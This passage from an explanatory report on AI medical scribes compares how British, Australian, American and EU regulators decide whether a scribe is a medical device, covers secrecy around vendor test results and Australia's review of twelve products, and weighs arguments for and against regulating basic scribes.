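In its guidance on the toolkit, the AMA calls establishing accountability "the first and most essential step" and starts with senior executives. Elsayed's matrix covers the work that follows. An executive can approve a budget for testing, but the hospital still needs to know who will run the test the morning after an update. Her proposal is also specific to scribes, while the toolkit covers medical AI in general.

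Guidance from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, is likely to influence them more. The commission published the voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, data security, monitoring, bias, training and the reporting of safety events. Much of this matches Elsayed's framework, and the main addition is confidential reporting to outside organisations, so that other hospitals can learn from one hospital's dosing error. Elsayed wants reports sent to the hospital's governance team and the vendor, but that alone wouldn't alert the vendor's other customers.

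Monitoring also has to cover how people use the scribe. The presentation with the tacrolimus error describes IMPACC, a platform for monitoring AI in clinical care. It tracks several things, including automation bias, loss of skills, and staff and patient experiences. If doctors at one clinic suddenly start signing drafts in half the time, the hospital should find out why before anyone is hurt.

### Secret test results

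A hospital buying an AI scribe often can't find out which one is safest. Contracts with vendors kept the Veterans Health Administration team from interpreting results for individual products, and Fox and colleagues identified the products in their study only as Scribes A, B and C.

The missing names matter because products differ, and a buyer who knows only the average can't tell which is best. In Anderson and colleagues' test, the four commercial scribes averaged between 1.4 and 3.0 potentially harmful errors per note. If those rates hold, a hospital that writes 100,000 notes a year would have about 160,000 fewer such errors in its drafts with the best product than with the worst.

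Secrecy also reduces the incentive to build a safer product. Buyers can easily compare prices and interfaces, and they can ask colleagues whether a scribe saves time. But if they can't compare error rates, a vendor that spends a year reducing dosing errors may lose sales to one that adds features instead.

Vendors can fairly object to publishing test results, because a small test on poor recordings could mislead buyers and results go out of date when the model changes. Publishing the recordings, scoring method and software version with the results would address much of this. A vendor could also respond with a newer test.

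The AMA's proposed disclosure law would help every buyer, but hospitals don't have to wait for it. A large health system can refuse to sign a contract that bars it from publishing its test results or sharing them with other hospitals. A four-doctor practice that couldn't run such tests itself could then read the results.

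## When regulators treat a note-taking tool as a medical device

A device regulator can demand test evidence for an AI scribe only if the scribe is legally a medical device. Otherwise, a hospital has to negotiate for that evidence itself. Vendors generally sell their scribes as administrative software.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in the UK, treats a tool that only records, transcribes or summarises a visit as administrative, and a tool that suggests a diagnosis or treatment as a medical device. It set out this distinction in *Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, guidance published on 29 July 2026. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) makes the same distinction in similar guidance, and all eight of its worked examples closely match British ones.

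### What the vendor intends

In British law, software is a medical device if its intended purpose includes diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The intended purpose is the use the manufacturer describes on the label, in the instructions and in promotional material, including websites and advertisements. Software doesn't become a device just because it is used in a hospital or built on a large language model. The MHRA gives the example of software that reproduces medical texts, which isn't a device because it only displays the text, even if a doctor uses it to help reach a diagnosis.

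A vendor can't avoid device status by stating "this product is not for diagnosis" if the product's features or sales material imply otherwise. The TGA also considers how a reasonable user would use the product, given its design and presentation.

A vendor's advertising can be enough to make a product a medical device. In one of the MHRA's examples, a scribe only summarises conversations, but it counts as a device because the vendor advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". A scribe with the same functions would not be a device if its vendor made no such claims.

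### Three features in one visit

In the invented cough visit, the patient mentioned that he couldn't breathe lying flat. The table shows how three features of a scribe might handle that remark.

| Feature | What the scribe writes | Status in Britain and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | "I can't breathe lying flat" | Administrative software |
| Summary | "Cough for three weeks. Breathless when lying flat." | Administrative software, if it adds nothing new and a clinician reviews it |
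| Suggested diagnosis | "Consider heart failure. Suggest an ultrasound scan of the heart." | Medical device, if the doctor mentioned neither |

The summary is the hardest of the three to classify. A language model has to select the important remarks to write it, and it left out the breathlessness in the earlier draft. Both regulators still count the feature as administrative because the vendor intends it only to report what people said.

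By contrast, the suggestion makes the product a medical device, even though it might have alerted the doctor to the breathlessness. Whether a feature is regulated depends on its purpose, and an unregulated feature can do as much damage as a regulated one when it fails.

Hallucinations also complicate the boundary between a note-taking tool and a medical device. In her slides *Software and AI compliance and reforms* (2026), Gabrielle Harradine, who works on device authorisation at the TGA, writes that a scribe crosses that boundary if it generates information about a diagnosis that nobody stated or discussed. Read literally, that would include a summary that invents a history of heart failure.

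The MHRA rules out this reading in Britain, stating that unintended outputs don't by themselves give a product a new intended purpose. It expects manufacturers to reduce the risk of hallucination through design before they rely on warnings. But its guidance doesn't cover products that aren't devices, so this expectation has little force for an ordinary AI scribe.

A scribe that suggests billing codes may or may not count as a medical device, depending on how it arrives at them. If the doctor says "heart failure", offering the matching code is an administrative task. If she never says it and the scribe infers the diagnosis from the patient's breathlessness, the product no longer fits the regulators' example of administrative coding. A vendor that promises to find codes doctors have missed should check whether its software only matches codes to stated diagnoses or also infers diagnoses.

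The two agencies differ on scribes that use older records. Both allow a scribe to add information from the patient's record to a draft letter, but the TGA's example adds the condition that the product does not determine what is relevant in the record. A letter about a patient with 20 years of records has to leave most of them out. A scribe that picks out an old heart attack for the cardiologist could therefore be administrative in Britain and a device in Australia.

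Even the Australian position isn't entirely clear. In a table elsewhere in the same guidance, the TGA treats selecting information as a device function only when the software does it to generate a diagnostic or treatment suggestion.

In all five examples of administrative products, both regulators assume that a clinician will review the output. They classify their example of a scribe that works without review as a device, but that product also orders tests by itself. The example therefore doesn't settle whether a scribe that only files unreviewed transcripts is a device.

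### What a device manufacturer has to do

Britain sorts general medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. The NHS's *Determining if a technology is a medical device* describes class I as generally low risk, classes IIa and IIb as medium risk, and class III as high risk.

Software that allows "direct diagnosis" is in class IIa. This includes software that provides decisive information for a diagnosis, such as the probability that a patient has a disease, if the vendor intends doctors to rely on that figure when choosing treatment. A scribe that suggests a diagnosis of heart failure would probably be in this class. Software for monitoring vital functions, where a change could mean immediate danger, is in class IIb. Other software devices are usually in class I.

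A device's class determines who checks that it meets the rules. An approved body, an independent organisation that certifies devices, must assess products in class IIa and above, while manufacturers of class I products declare for themselves that they comply.

According to *Ambient scribing in the NHS*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, manufacturers of a tool that counts as a medical device must also register with the MHRA, monitor the product after sale and report serious incidents through the regulator's Yellow Card scheme.

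In Australia, a medical device must meet the Essential Principles, the legal requirements for safety and performance. The supplier must also enter it in the Australian Register of Therapeutic Goods before selling it, unless an exemption applies.

One TGA exemption covers software that only supports clinical decisions. To qualify, the software must make recommendations to health professionals without replacing their judgement, show how it generated those recommendations, and not analyse information from another medical device. The supplier must notify the TGA and still meet the Essential Principles.

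A scribe that suggested heart failure from the conversation alone might be exempt from regulation as a medical device, but not if it also interpreted a trace from the hospital's heart monitor. The exemption also requires the software to show how it reached its recommendation. This could be difficult for a language model, which can write a convincing explanation that doesn't reflect how it produced the answer.

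### Australia's review of twelve products

The Australian review grew out of the TGA's July 2025 report, *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Medical Device Software including Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Medical Republic's *Vendors want AI scribe clarity, welcome TGA review*, the agency observed in the report that scribes frequently provided diagnoses and treatment options, and said this indicated that they needed approval before sale.

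The TGA then identified about 100 suppliers and sent them a voluntary survey, which 40 answered. It examined the 12 most widely used scribes more closely. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* (2026) reported the results on 29 October.

Eight of the 12 had functions "likely to meet the definition of a medical device". The agency needed more information about two others and considered the last two unlikely to be devices. The companies behind the 12 included Heidi, Lyrebird, Microsoft, Abby Health, VoiceBox and iMedX, but their products weren't necessarily among the eight.

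The "eight of 12" result concerns the products' legal status. The reviewers looked at public information, material from developers, complaints and expert opinion, according to Medical Forum's *Should AI scribes used in clinical practice be regulated?*. They didn't play recordings to the scribes and count errors, so the result doesn't measure how many of the products write unsafe notes. It also can't be applied to all 100 or so suppliers, because the most popular scribes may have more features than the rest.

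During the review, a TGA spokesperson told Medical Forum that no scribe was on the Australian register. Together, the two findings suggest that several widely used products were on sale without the registration they needed. They don't prove that all eight suppliers broke the law, because the agency wrote "likely" and some of the products might qualify for the decision-support exemption.

Tracey Duffy, who heads the TGA's product quality division, was more critical of suppliers at a conference in Sydney on 3 August. The Medical Republic's *TGA flags compliance action on AI scribes as review finds safety* (2026) quotes her as reporting "scope creep", AI that influenced clinicians' decisions, and a lack of transparency. Her team also found weak monitoring and poor control of foreseeable risks. She said the review had moved into compliance action, which could come over the next 12 months.

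The TGA's penalties range from warning letters and fines to criminal prosecution, but Harradine's slides put voluntary and assisted compliance first. A supplier can also comply by removing the feature that makes its scribe a device, which may be the cheapest solution for a company with a popular note-taking product and a little-used "insights" button.

### What the suppliers say

Before the results came out, several suppliers had said their products weren't medical devices. Thomas Kelly, the chief executive of Heidi, told Information Age in 2025 that the company's scribe had no features that would make it one (*TGA stepping up regulation of AI scribes in healthcare*). He welcomed the regulator's attention and said Heidi would engage with the regulator before giving the product a therapeutic purpose. Akuru, which makes i-scribe, also said its product wasn't a device.

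In Lyrebird's *TGA Regulation and AI Scribes* (2026), Adrian Lee writes that the company's scribe makes no suggestions that weren't stated in the consultation. He argues that such a tool is easier to deploy, audit and explain to patients. This is also a sales argument, but a clinic can check the first claim by looking for such suggestions in the drafts.

These statements predate the results and describe the products as they were then. Scribe makers were still classifying their products as administrative tools in October, Information Age reported.

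The TGA accepts that some suppliers may never have considered whether the rules applied to them. This is believable, since 78% of respondents to the agency's 2024 consultation called the AI information on its website inadequate, according to Harradine. The TGA has since published detailed examples, so the excuse is now weaker.

Duffy said the TGA planned no new legislation because the existing rules were flexible enough. Australia's problem is therefore mostly enforcement. The rules already covered a scribe that suggests diagnoses, but suppliers could add that function without the regulator noticing.

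### Britain's change of emphasis

In June 2025, NHS England told health service organisations to stop using AI scribes that weren't registered for medical use, according to conference slides by the health law researcher Megan Prictor. In July 2026, the MHRA's guidance placed products that only transcribe, summarise, draft letters or suggest codes outside medical device law.

MedDeviceGuide's *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) AI Scribe Medical Device Qualification Guide* quotes the MHRA's announcement that the guidance "does not change the law". The guidance still affects what a cautious hospital can buy, because the regulator has now confirmed that a scribe limited to summaries needs no device certification.

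On the same day, the heads of digital technology at NHS England and of the MHRA wrote to hospital leaders. In NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), they ask boards to make sure that:

- users review and approve the output before anyone relies on it for care
- staff know the tool's limits and how to report incidents
- someone checks whether a new function changes the product's legal status
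- contracts give the organisation rights to monitor performance, audit compliance and manage changes, including when the vendor updates its AI model.

These expectations apply whether or not the scribe is a medical device. They resemble Elsayed's organisational layer, and the one on model updates is more specific than anything about contracts in her framework. But the letter doesn't set a maximum error rate or say how a hospital should measure the error rate.

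The letter's plans for doctors' time also conflict. NHS England hopes scribes will help create capacity for more appointments, starting in outpatient clinics, but those appointments could take up the time doctors need for the review the letter requires.

Vendors also face uncertainty about NHS England's registry of self-certified scribe suppliers. Bird & Bird advises that suppliers will generally need to register their product as a medical device to be listed. The letter asks for device certification only "where applicable". Lawyers could therefore tell a company whose scribe only writes summaries to register a product that the MHRA doesn't regard as a device.

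The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* was published on 10 September 2026. In the foreword, the commission's chairs, a hospital doctor and a general practitioner, write that regulators need evidence of a technology's benefits, safety and later consequences. They also want every recommendation judged by its effect on everyone, not only on the majority. For AI scribes, that supports testing with patients who have accents or speech disorders as well as reporting average performance.

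The report has chapters on proportionate regulation over a product's lifecycle, responsibility across the health system, and trust and transparency. Lifecycle regulation continues after a product goes on sale, which suits software that vendors keep updating. According to NHS England, the MHRA's July guidance already reflects the commission's call for a clear approach that is proportionate to risk. The commission can only advise, so its report doesn't change any scribe's regulatory status.

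More evidence may come from England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body. According to MedDeviceGuide, it is investigating AI scribes in hospitals and expects to publish its findings in summer 2027.

### The United States and the European Union

Congress set the main American boundary between medical devices and other health software in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The act's definition of a device excludes software for the administrative support of a health care facility. It also excludes software for some electronic patient records, unless it is meant to interpret or analyse them for diagnosis or treatment. A scribe that only drafts notes fits the purpose of these exclusions, although Congress wrote them before language models could do this.

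Under the American rule, software that makes recommendations to clinicians can also fall outside the definition of a medical device. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and the clinician must be able to review the basis for each recommendation so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software. In the cough visit, a scribe that suggested heart failure and quoted the remark about lying flat would have a better claim to this exclusion than one that displayed only the diagnosis. The British rule is stricter, because the suggestion alone makes the scribe a device.

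In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on decision-support software, relaxing its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

Federal rules on health records are meant instead to let users see how a tool works. A rule finalised in 2023 required makers of certified record systems to tell users how developers had built and tested predictive decision-support tools. The government proposed removing much of this requirement in December 2025. The 2023 rule concerned predictions and recommendations, so it never clearly covered a scribe that only drafts notes.

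Some states have passed disclosure laws instead. A 2025 Illinois law requires therapists to give clients written notice and get their consent before using AI to support a session that they record or transcribe. A Texas law passed the same year requires providers to tell patients when they use AI in relation to a health service or treatment, which could include a scribe. Neither law requires testing the notes for accuracy.

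The European Union's Medical Device Regulation also relies on intended purpose, but it classifies software more strictly. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher, so an outside body has to assess it. The MHRA points out that the regulation also applies in Northern Ireland, so a vendor's insights feature could face different rules in Belfast and Glasgow.

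### The case for regulating more scribes

The Royal College of Physicians objected to the British guidance within days. It argues that by leaving basic scribes outside device law, the MHRA puts responsibility on individual clinicians and hospitals instead of sharing it within a regulated framework. It also warns that similar products could face different rules because of how vendors market them rather than how they work in a clinic.

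The MHRA's own example of two identical scribes supports the second objection. The two are equally likely to omit an allergy from a summary, however they are advertised. The distinction still has some logic, since a doctor who has read that a scribe "guides diagnosis" may trust it more.

Doctors and patient advocates have also complained that the guidance relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they aren't trained to assess, according to BMJ Group's *AI scribes*. A doctor can't tell from her own patients whether her scribe makes twice as many medication errors as a competing product.

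In *Off the Record*, the campaign group Digital Rights Watch calls for Australia to register all scribes as medical devices. It also wants the government's AI Safety Institute to test scribes for bias across accents, languages, gender and cultures, publish the results and create a national list of approved tools. Publishing the results would help because researchers who have tested commercial scribes often can't reveal which product did worst.

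But device status alone might not bring that testing. If Britain put every basic scribe in class I, vendors would have to register, monitor their products and report serious incidents, but no outside body would assess the software before sale. Independent testing would require a higher class or a separate scheme. New Zealand has tried something closer to a separate scheme. Prictor reports that a national expert group there endorsed Heidi's scribe and conditionally endorsed three others.

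The argument about functions added after purchase is stronger. A hospital might buy a scribe that writes summaries, then find months later that an update has added a button for suggested diagnoses. Both regulators require the vendor to reassess the product when this happens. *Digital Scribes*, the TGA's request for information from suppliers, states that they must apply for registration before supplying a new device feature.

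The Australian review suggests that vendors don't reliably follow this rule. A regulator that has never registered a product also has no file to compare the new version with. Requiring vendors to register even basic scribes and declare major updates would make such changes easier to notice.

### The case against

Sean Stevens, who chairs the digital health group of the Royal Australian College of General Practitioners, thinks the current definition is sensible. He told newsGP, in *‘Little oversight’: Officials air AI scribe worries*, that scribes should count as medical devices only if they help make a diagnosis or recommend treatment. He thinks the most important thing is that the doctor keeps clinical oversight.

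The strongest part of this argument is the comparison between the scribe and what it replaces. Device regulators don't approve the notes clinicians write themselves, and those notes leave things out too. If full device approval delayed a scribe by a year, doctors would spend that year writing their own notes, with the exhaustion that the randomised trials found scribes could reduce.

Small vendors also can't afford certification as easily as Microsoft can. Vendors responding to the TGA's 2025 report asked for clear guidance that wouldn't stifle innovation, according to The Medical Republic. In *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), the British technology trade association techUK also welcomed the MHRA's clarity. Both groups benefit from lighter rules, but their wish for certainty is reasonable, because a company can't plan a product if it doesn't know which features need approval.

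Strict rules can also slow improvements. If a vendor needed new approval for every change to its model's instructions, a fix for a dosing error might reach clinics months later. But letting vendors update freely isn't safe either, because a sensible-looking change to the instructions made the notes much worse in Asgari's experiments. A rule could let vendors make urgent corrections at once but require them to repeat a standard set of tests and report the results soon afterwards.

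The weakest argument against regulation is that clinicians' review already provides enough protection. Physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages, and no study shows that they do much better with scribe notes. Regulators have left basic scribes unregulated partly because they expect clinicians to review the notes.

According to The Medical Republic, Duffy said that making approval easier for AI products would depend on better monitoring after sale, and that the necessary systems weren't yet in place. Her reasoning also applies to products that need no approval, because information about what goes wrong after sale becomes more important if a regulator doesn't check a scribe beforehand.

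Prictor's slides describe three options for Australia: leaving basic scribes outside the rules, creating an exempt category for them, or registering them fully. The exempt category fits the evidence best. Errors in summaries are common enough to justify requiring vendors to report incidents, announce updates and publish error rates. There is less evidence that a long approval process for every basic scribe would prevent enough harm to justify the delay. Features that suggest diagnoses or order tests are different, because a doctor can't check their output just by remembering the conversation.

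### Which of Elsayed's demands device law would meet

Medical device law could help with several of the controls in Elsayed's framework, but only for scribes that count as medical devices. In Britain, the law doesn't cover products that do no more than produce summaries.

| What Elsayed wants | What device law could add | What it would leave undone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy tests with noise, accents and speech disorders | Evidence that the product performs as its manufacturer claims | Tests in the clinic's own rooms and with its own patients |
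| Monitoring and incident reports | A duty on the manufacturer to track problems and report serious incidents | Getting clinicians to notice errors and report them |
| Clear responsibility | Named duties for the manufacturer | Deciding who in the hospital corrects the record and tells the patient |
| A minimum review before signing | Instructions and screen designs that make errors easier to find | The time and attention to read the draft |
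| Informed consent and a real right to refuse | Very little | Asking the patient, and having another way to write the note |
| Limits on keeping audio | Very little, unless privacy affects the device's safety or performance | A deletion date in the contract or in privacy law |

Consent is the clearest gap. The TGA tells patients that they can withdraw consent at any time and that a clinician should then offer another way to record the visit. But the agency doesn't regulate informed consent or clinical practice, as its spokesperson told Medical Forum. A patient with a complaint has to go to the clinic or to Ahpra, which regulates Australian health practitioners. Registering every scribe wouldn't have helped XY, the hypothetical patient who gave in because the clinic had no plan for working without one.

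Device law doesn't cover billing either. Harradine's slides list reimbursement among the things the TGA doesn't regulate, so a scribe could meet every device requirement and still lead to bills for work that nobody did. According to newsGP, Australian officials noted that some suppliers advertised a "30% revenue increase with no additional hours or patient consultations" and raised the implications for the public insurance scheme.

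Regulation would also have a limited effect on how doctors review their notes. A regulator could require a manufacturer to show that typical users find a wrong dose on its screen, much as infusion pump makers test whether nurses can set the rate correctly. This test would expose a product that buries the medication list in a block of text, but not whether a doctor with 25 patients that day reads the list, which depends on how her hospital schedules appointments.
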